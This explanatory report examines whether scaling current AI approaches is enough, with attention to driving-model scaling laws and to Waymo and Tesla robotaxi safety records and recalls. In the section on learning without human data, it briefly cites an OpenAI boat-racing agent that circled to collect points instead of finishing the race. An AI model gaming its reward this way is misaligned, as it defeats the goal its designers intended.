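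AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it was starting with fundamental research and was not the kind of startup that releases a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said in Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* that the company was still at the research stage in September 2026 and had no plans to announce products.

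So far, JEPA has more clearly improved efficiency than added new abilities. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a model of images and language with 1.6 billion parameters. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that VL-JEPA matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. A developer with more computing power could get the same performance from the older design.

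It is also unclear whether a model needs LeCun's architecture to form abstract representations. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model formed an internal picture of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, models gave almost flawless driving directions for New York City, but their internal map contained impossible routes. Both tasks use discrete symbols, the kind of data LeCun thinks suits language models, but the driving experiment shows that even with such data, good predictions don't guarantee a good world model.

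Systems that generate video are a more direct test of his claim about pixels. Google's Genie 3 produces photorealistic scenes that an agent can move through, which is more than we might expect if predicting pixels were hopeless. But the scenes last only a few minutes, and the agent can take few actions in them. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says such worlds can look flawless from above but fail when someone drives through them.

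### Do errors add up over a long output?

LeCun regards the production of a single token as a reaction, with no reasoning behind it. Language models compensate by writing out many intermediate steps. But he has also argued that a longer output gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has a probability e of being wrong, and one wrong step spoils the result, then the chance that all n steps are right is:

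P = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% chance of error per step, the chance that every step succeeds is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. In practice, errors may cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine out of ten tasks and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. A model that makes independent errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them also completes about 90% of 100-step tasks with no uncorrected errors.

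LeCun's argument is stronger where mistakes are hard to notice or undo. A model can run code to see whether it works, but it has no such test for a business plan, and a robot can't undo dropping a glass. Even in these cases, the formula doesn't show that a new idea is necessary. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This problem would require a new idea only if making models larger no longer reduced their errors per step or improved their ability to correct them.

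### Learning without human data, or with added rules

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 to 2026, thinks AI should learn from its own experience rather than from human data. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a startup that will train systems entirely this way. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that beat the chess engine Stockfish without studying any example games. AlphaZero's method of learning might carry over to other fields, even though the tricks it learned in chess would not.

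Chess is an unusually good case for this method, because the rules define exactly who has won and a computer can play millions of games. Many real tasks have no such clear reward. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. AlphaStar also gives reason to doubt Silver's view, since it failed to learn from scratch even though StarCraft II has a clear winner.

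Marcus has long argued for *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and concepts that a program can manipulate. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) objects that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He points to Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still gave him a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. He accepts that scale may be part of the solution but thinks reliable AI will probably need new ideas as well.

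In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi of IBM describes a simple version of such a system, in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. Yuan Cao has a more ambitious version in mind. He thinks the human mind keeps revising a graph of connected concepts, which lets people form ideas beyond what they already know. In his view, a trained language model can only recombine what it has stored, so the symbolic part would have to keep changing.

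The history of symbolic AI is a reason for caution. In the 1970s researchers turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules, but the program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words. Rossi's neurosymbolic version avoids most of this problem because it still relies mostly on a neural network. But developers already train language models with programs that check their code and mathematics. If that counts as neurosymbolic, people who think scale is enough can reasonably say that the idea is already part of the methods they are scaling.

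### Where the critics disagree

| Critic | What is missing | How to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of the world that ignores unpredictable detail | Learn from video and sensors, then from acting |
| Silver | Learning from the system's own experience | Trial and error, with no human data |
| Marcus and Rossi | Dependable reasoning | Combine networks with explicit rules |
| Cao | Concepts that can change after training | Join a language model to a symbolic procedure |

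LeCun and Silver disagree about how much a system can learn by watching. LeCun points out that babies learn a great deal in their first three months, when they can barely affect anything around them. The chapter on robots and other embodied systems in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is closer to Silver's position. It argues that passively watching video does not teach an agent how to act. LeCun's plan also includes a stage of learning from action, so the dispute is partly about the balance between watching and acting.

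The neurosymbolic camp has less in common with the others. Cao wants to build in the kind of structure that Sutton warns against in his bitter lesson, while Silver's program is nearly a pure application of that lesson. LeCun wants new neural networks rather than a return to rules. When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, LeCun publicly mocked him, although both now think that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI.

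If even one of these critics is right, scale is not enough, so its defenders need to answer each of them. But the critics' shared belief that something is missing would be stronger evidence if they agreed on what is missing.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

For its 2025 report, the AAAI asked its community how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely." The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports this result. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models.

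The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the questions on AGI, though TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presents it as a share of all 475. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

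These answers also predate most of the gains from reinforcement learning and the release of GPT-6 Astra. The AAAI published the report in March 2025, after work that began in summer 2024 and 18 months before Astra came out. The question also didn't measure how much respondents thought was missing, so they could have answered "unlikely" whether they expected AGI to need one more discovery or six.

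## Whether driving software improves predictably with more data and compute

Driving is a narrower skill than general intelligence, so it is easier to test whether scale improves it. Several developers have trained similar driving models on increasing amounts of data and found that average error falls along a fairly smooth curve, much as it does for language models. But most of the curves flatten toward a minimum error, and results are less consistent when the model has to control a simulated car.

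### From sensor data to a path

A driving system has to find the things around it, predict where they will go and choose a path. Many companies have built a separate module for each job. An *end-to-end* system instead uses one network to turn sensor data into a path, usually a list of points the car should pass through over the next few seconds. A controller turns the first part of the path into steering and braking, and the system plans again a fraction of a second later.

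Most of these networks learn by imitation. They receive part of a recorded drive and predict the path the human driver took next, and training reduces the distance between the predicted path and the real one. An *open-loop* test measures the same distance on new recordings. The recording follows the human's path whatever the model predicts, so the model's mistakes never affect its later inputs.

In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its choices affect what happens next. A model that steers slightly too far left at every step soon reaches the edge of the lane. Careful human drivers seldom go there, so the training data has few examples of it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weakness comes from copying human drives, and that collecting more of them will not remove it.

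### Waymo's scaling study

The largest study of planning, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, divided into 541 million overlapping examples. The models receive a map of the road and five seconds of history, including the positions of nearby road users and the state of traffic lights, but no camera images. They predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The models are Transformers that choose each movement from a fixed list, as a language model chooses its next token.

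The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets. For each budget they found the best balance between model size and data. If C is compute, N is the best number of parameters and D is the best number of examples, then:

- N grows as C^0.63 (plus or minus 0.08 in the exponent)
- D grows as C^0.44 (plus or minus 0.06).

The best model size therefore grows about 1.5 times as fast as the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly equal rates for language.

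Suppose the best model for some budget has 100 million parameters and trains on 500,000 hours of driving. With 100 times the compute, the best model would have about 18 times as many parameters (100^0.63), or 1.8 billion. It would need about 7.6 times as much driving (100^0.44), or 3.8 million hours. A thousand cars recording 20 hours a day could collect the extra 3.3 million hours in under six months, which is expensive but doesn't require a new idea.

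As compute increased, the models' error fell along a power law toward a constant floor. A power law without the constant fitted less well because the measurements curved toward this floor. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether the floor reflects the real unpredictability of traffic. They suspect it comes mainly from the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene. If so, more varied data and richer inputs would lower the floor.

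Open-loop errors fell along with the training loss. For the closed-loop test, the team gave each model a route and had it drive through 30-second simulated scenarios. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell roughly as a power law of compute plus a constant. This is good evidence that scale improves driving itself and not only the match with recordings. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a model could fail less often by keeping up better with the human driver's progress while colliding just as often. The authors also caution that their compute budgets, which span a little over a hundredfold, are too narrow a range to establish a law for the driving measures.

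Those models relied on other software to find the road users, a task Waymo studied separately in *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The team used up to about 50 million examples to train networks with 25 million to 483 million parameters to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). Larger models and more data both reduced the error, but the gains diminished, and the team did not find the strong scaling law seen in language. Possible reasons include repetitive driving data and the quality of the labels, most of which another model had generated.

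### Where end-to-end driving levels off

In April 2025, researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA published a study of a simple end-to-end system. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained it on ten datasets, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The main version took a single image from the front camera, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn". It predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. They measured how far the end of this path was from the real one, and scaled the errors so that the largest was 1. If x is the number of hours, their fit is:

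error = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours this gives 0.581, which is already close to the floor of 0.543. The last doubling of the data reduced the actual error only from 93.6 to 91.2 centimeters. The fit also gives the extra driving needed for further gains:

| Further cut in error | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |
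| 7% | no amount is enough |

Even these figures may be optimistic. A curve fitted to the runs of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for a result that took 8,192.

But this floor was specific to one network. When the researchers enlarged the model from 18.4 million to 31.5 million parameters, it matched the smaller model's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, or 63% less. A developer who only collected more data would have reached what looked like a limit, but a larger model could get past it.

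The closed-loop results were worse. On two simulated highway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road leveled off at about one kilometer once the training data reached 256 hours. Larger models did not help, and neither did altering the training images to narrow the gap between real and simulated scenes. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding examples of how to recover from mistakes, or training the model in closed loop.

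This seems to conflict with Waymo's result, but Waymo's models received a clean description of the scene and several seconds of history, while NVIDIA's worked from single images and then had to handle simulated ones. The plateau shows that better imitation doesn't guarantee better driving, but it doesn't show that closed-loop driving always levels off. Open-loop scores are still a poor guide to closed-loop ability when designs differ. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that complex designs have reached nearly human scores on open-loop benchmarks, but that these scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability.

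Changing the training method is one way past such a plateau. Rowe and colleagues trained a network by having copies of it drive among one another in a simple simulated world made of boxes, then adapted it to real camera images. Its driving improved steadily with more practice. On a closed-loop benchmark, the system averaged 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same planner trained on human drives. On the benchmark's hardest scenes, however, it scored 21.6, while the planner trained on human drives scored 32.5.

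*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) adds a world-model task to the training and argues that this increases the benefit of extra data. If that holds at larger scales, a new training task could bring improvements that would come only slowly from more data alone.

### Choosing which data to add

Results also depend on which drives a developer adds. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, collected 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving, and sorted them into 23 types of scenario. Open-loop error fell in proportion to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes about 40 times the data. They found no such law in closed-loop tests, where safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000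 demonstrations.

The researchers then kept the total at 2 million demonstrations and increased the share of two rare maneuvers that the model handled badly. Increasing the examples of one kind of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836 cut its open-loop error by 33%. For joining a highway from a side road, going from 643 to 2,569 examples cut the error by about a quarter. If the lane change followed the overall curve, it would take about 15 million more randomly chosen demonstrations to get the same improvement as adding 17,000 examples of that lane change.

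This supports the view that the obstacle is quantitative, as long as developers know which situations to look for. Zheng and colleagues also tested situations they had left out of the training data, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse there than in similar situations it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, apparently because the model could combine high-speed driving with what it had learned about passing obstacles at low speed. More data can therefore help a model handle new combinations of familiar things. We can't tell from this experiment what happens when a situation has no familiar parts.

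Developers can also automate the choice of which data to add. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided recordings into groups, fitted a scaling curve to each, and repeatedly added clips from the group with the largest predicted gain. Their method beat other selection methods while using up to 80% less data, and matched training on the full dataset with 42% fewer clips. But their score combined many driving rules, so it too could improve while a rare failure stayed the same.

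### What models learn about other cars

A driving model can score well without predicting traffic well, because in most scenes it only needs to follow the car ahead at a safe distance. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore examined what information driving models contain. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input, to predict where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They compared it with a probe trained on the raw input to see how much the network's processing improved the predictions.

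Researchers trained an imitation model on increasing amounts of data, drawn from about 90,000 nine-second scenes in a public Waymo dataset. The model's closed-loop results improved but began to level off after about 20,000 scenes. The probe's advantage had stopped growing by about 10,000 scenes. With more data, the model got better at ignoring distant cars, but it still did not single out the nearby cars that were getting closer.

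A more serious problem was that the probe's signal for the other vehicle was weak and diffuse two to four seconds before a crash and became strong only in the last second. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 meters in a second, which is not enough distance to stop. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, crashed much less often but showed a similar pattern in its few collisions.

The researchers also removed the other vehicles from some scenes. This should have made driving easier, but the models drove off the road more often, which suggests that they partly relied on traffic to stay on it. Such reliance is a sign of a missing concept, but the effect shrank as the training data grew, as we would expect if the models only lacked examples.

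When Jeon and colleagues edited the internal values that represented another car's future position, the planned path changed accordingly in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model. The models could therefore often use a better prediction when they had one, so their main weakness seems to be failing to make that prediction early enough.

The whole dataset is only about 225 hours, roughly one two-thousandth of what Waymo used in its planning study, and excludes scenes with traffic lights. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about commercial systems. The late warnings matter more, because a developer who looks only at average scores could miss them.

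### Tesla's bet

Tesla has committed more publicly than most companies to the view that scale will be enough. It uses cameras rather than lidar and has replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a single learned network. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said separate modules had been easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

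Elluswamy also appealed to Sutton's bitter lesson, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on one of his talks. The network has to reduce about 2 billion input tokens, mostly patches of video from the last 30 seconds, to two outputs, steering and acceleration. Tesla's customers can supply 500 years of driving data a day, or over 4 million hours, which is more than the 3.8 million in the example above. But most of it is boring, so Tesla uses automatic triggers to pick out useful moments. Its advantage comes more from the number of rare events it can find than from its total hours.

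Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to some customers on November 21, 2026. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says it has roughly ten times as many parameters as the version it replaces, but Tesla has not published the numbers. In the release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla says the rate of critical interventions has improved 25-fold. It credits an upgraded vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images, which it trained on millions of internet videos.

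We can't tell from this how much a tenfold increase in size improves driving, because Tesla changed the training data and other parts of the system at the same time. It also gave no absolute figures for interventions, as UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* points out. A 25-fold improvement could mean a change from one critical intervention every 1,000 miles to one every 25,000, or from one every 100,000 to one every 2.5 million. The second would be much closer to what a car needs to drive without supervision.

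### How large a model fits in a car

A car has to make decisions on its own computer, and at 65 mph it travels about 15 meters in half a second, whereas a chatbot can run in a data center and take several seconds to answer. Tesla's current computer, known as AI4 or HW4, has 16 gigabytes of memory per chip and can read about 384 gigabytes per second, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla’dan otonom sürüş için yeni FSD bilgisayarı*.

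These figures put a rough upper limit on the network's size. If the network runs once for every camera frame, 36 times a second, the computer can read at most about 10.7 gigabytes per run. At one byte per parameter, that allows about 10 billion parameters if the network uses all of them in every run. The practical limit is lower, because the images and intermediate results also take up memory and bandwidth. A model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, would be far too slow.

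A driverless car also needs spare computing capacity to stop safely if a chip fails. Playtech's *Elon Musk spune cât de aproape e Tesla de limita computerului AI4* reports that Tesla has not explained in detail how much of AI4 it reserves for this. Musk considers AI4 sufficient for unsupervised driving and plans to use its successor, AI5, in Tesla's humanoid robots instead.

The limit on size is less severe than it sounds. Waymo's planning study found that, for the same training compute, the best driving model is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, and the 1.8-billion-parameter model in the example above would fit in AI4's memory. Developers can also train a large model in a data center and use its outputs to train a smaller one, a method called *distillation*. Li and colleagues used this method to improve their smallest network's detection score by 4.7%. Developers can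 also find room for larger models on existing chips. In 2024 Tesla expected AI5 to allow five times as many parameters, according to autoevolution's *Musk Drops New Hint That HW3 Is Soon To Become Obsolete*. But Tesla now runs the much larger version 15 on AI4.

### Average error and rare failures

Average driving error follows scaling laws, falling predictably with more data and compute, at least over the ranges researchers have tested. The gains diminish, but larger models and better-chosen data have lowered some of the apparent limits on how far error can fall. For ordinary driving, most of the remaining improvement seems to be a matter of scale. The evidence from closed-loop tests is mixed, and none of these studies shows that serious failures in rare situations fall at the same rate as average error.

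The average can't settle this because rare scenes barely affect it. Suppose a model's path is off by 1 meter in 999 scenes and by 10 meters in one rare scene. If its error in the ordinary scenes falls by 10%, its average error falls by 9.9%, even though the rare scene is as dangerous as before. If the developer instead eliminates the error in the rare scene, the average falls by only 1%. Training that minimizes average error therefore puts little weight on the rare scene, and a developer looking at a scaling curve of that average could easily miss that the model still fails there.

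A developer could run a better test by training the same system at, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute, with data to match. Each version would drive in closed loop through thousands of rare situations, sorted by type, including some types kept out of the training data. The developer would report collisions and other serious failures for each type. Before testing the largest version, the developer would publish a forecast of its performance based on the smaller versions' results.

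The slopes would show how much more compute and data the system needed for each type. A type that did not improve while the others did would point to a qualitative bottleneck, provided the same failures occurred on real roads. If they did not, the simulator might be at fault.

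## Rare events and reliability on public roads

Driverless cars have now traveled far enough to count the rare failures that average error doesn't show. Waymo's cars have covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and they are involved in crashes that injure people much less often than human drivers are. In 2026 they also drove into closed freeway lanes in April, May, October and November, although the company changed how they handle closures after both the April and May incidents.

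### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, remembers a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in a car from what is now Waymo. He thought then that the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained the long wait as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each further nine cuts failures tenfold and, in his experience, takes about as much work as the one before. He estimates that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

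To turn this into a forecast, we have to define an attempt. Suppose it is a 10-mile trip, and the demonstration fails on one trip in ten. Patel put the human rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or one every 40,000 trips. The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 9.2 million trips.

| Target | Trips per failure | Nines | Time needed after the demonstration, at Tesla's pace |
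|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10 | 1 | none |
| Human mistakes (Patel's figure) | 40,000 | 4.6 | 6 to 9 years |
| US road deaths | 9.2 million | 7 | 10 to 15 years |

A car can therefore look almost finished for a decade.

Karpathy's rule still implies faster progress than the scaling curves do. With the exponent of 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues found for open-loop error, each further nine would take about 200,000 times as much data. No company could collect enough data to gain several nines that way. If each nine takes a constant amount of work, much of the progress must come from something other than a larger random sample of driving, such as better-chosen examples or new methods. Karpathy counts all of this as work, so his rule gives a rough idea of how long progress will take but doesn't identify the bottleneck.

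### How many miles prove safety

A company also has to show how many nines it has reached, and for rare events that takes a great many miles. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is:

P = (1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

After N miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is the rate r at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. That chance is e^(−rN), and setting it to 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/N.

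In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive that far without a death before the company could say with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. RAND calculated that this would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

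Smaller totals are very weak evidence about death rates. Driving 2 million miles without a death gives an upper bound of 3 deaths per 2 million miles, so it rules out only rates above about one per 670,000 miles. Cars 100 times as deadly as human drivers would still have about an 11% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

One incident in N miles raises the upper bound on the incident rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so a company needs roughly 60% more miles to support the same claim. Live in the Future, a website that applied this kind of test to Tesla, overstates the effect when it writes that one incident resets the clock.

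The formula assumes that events are independent and that their rate stays the same, but neither assumption holds well for robotaxis. When a company changes its software, miles driven with the earlier version become weaker evidence about the cars now on the road. Every car in a fleet also runs much the same software, so a street layout that causes an error in one car may cause errors in others.

### Waymo's crash record

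Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

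The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo still has are rear-end crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of earlier crashes by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software may not be able to prevent many of these crashes.

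Waymo counts every crash its cars had, regardless of fault, and compares the total with police records from the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common on dense city streets. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo has published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data.

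Critics doubt that Waymo's crash rate can be fairly compared with that of human drivers. According to Fortune (2026), David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo adjusts for place but not for time of day, and its human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't compare its crash rate with theirs. It can partly answer the objection that its cars do better only because they are newer than most. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

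The best independent check is an IIHS study, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure covers only injury crashes and uses a benchmark weighted toward busy streets, which probably explains part of the difference. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but only a very large bias could account for all of it.

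Two gaps in Waymo's safety comparison matter more for the question of bottlenecks. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven few miles, so the 82% reduction doesn't show how they handle the closed freeway lanes that led to California's ban.

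We also can't use Waymo's headline figures to tell whether its cars are still improving. The reported reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. These figures are cumulative and combine many versions of the software, so they would change slowly even if the newest version were much better or worse.

### Tesla's first driverless miles

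Tesla has a much shorter record. After missing several earlier dates for a driverless service, it launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that Tesla's driverless fleet had covered 380,000 miles by late July 2026 and a million by early September. By October 18 the total was 3.1 million. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports that about two-thirds of those miles were in Austin and most of the rest in Dallas and Houston, with about 50,000 or 60,000 each in Orlando, Tampa and Miami. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include miles with a monitor.

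Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments in the 3.1 million driverless miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If Tesla's cars crashed at that rate, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 9,000, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But it doesn't show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo, because a fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would average about two over that distance and have none about one time in eight. The record shows almost nothing about the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, because Tesla estimates that human drivers would have hit only about 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists over that distance.

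The comparison also depends on whether Tesla's estimate of human crashes applies to the roads its cars use. The cars drive mostly at low speeds, in limited areas and off highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In 43 crash reports to NHTSA, the highest speed before a crash was 29 mph and the median was 1 mph. Only 113,000 of the driverless miles were in rain.

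Tesla's clean record also excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between their launch and January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Excluding those miles is reasonable in a count of driverless miles, but the remaining total is small, about one-ninetieth of Waymo's. Waymo's worst problems of 2026 appeared only after its fleet had grown much larger than Tesla's is now.

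### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* reports that an empty Waymo encountered a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but still had to pause service in Atlanta in May after a car stopped in flood water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*.

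The freeway failures began in the same month and came back after each attempt to stop them:

| Date | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Paused freeway rides, updated the software from June 16 and returned on June 25 |
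| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Was still offering freeway rides |
| November 9 | Three more incidents | Stopped freeway rides nationwide on November 11, when California imposed its ban |

The spring dates come from NHTSA and from the filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The June dates come from *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and the autumn counts come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

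California's ban also followed an incident on November 6, when highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. A Waymo tried to get around them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The DMV called the company's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety. Waymo had no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no final remedy by the end of the month, so the cars stay off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. A car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had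 finished updating the software for this problem on November 6.

Waymo's fix for how its cars respond to school buses is also in dispute. In September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo changed the software late that year. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the known violations happened after it.

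These failures differ from the crashes that Waymo is good at avoiding. In January one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that Waymo says an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Safety there depended on seeing a person and braking quickly, but at a closed lane or an officer's signal the car also has to work out what people want it to do.

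### Too few examples or no grasp of a closure

The first argument for a quantitative bottleneck is that Waymo opened freeway driving to the public only in November 2025, and closures vary a great deal. In April the cars missed signs at a ramp, in May they drove between cones, and Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances". Each of these may be a rare layout that the training data barely covered. Rivers's list of autumn incidents starts more than three months after the cars returned to freeways, as we might expect if the June update had removed the more common failures. Waymo also attributed the May incidents partly to the cars putting too much priority on avoiding other hazards, which sounds like a balance that engineers can adjust.

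The other reading is that the cars still lack a concept of a closed road. This would explain why the changes Waymo made after April and again after May failed on new layouts, and why cars that entered roadworks could keep going at speed even though workers and equipment should have been a second warning. The flood recall describes a similar problem. A car that slows for water and then drives in has apparently detected the water without treating the road as impassable. The officer's signal is perhaps the clearest example, since a person knows that an order to stop still holds when a truck briefly hides the officer.

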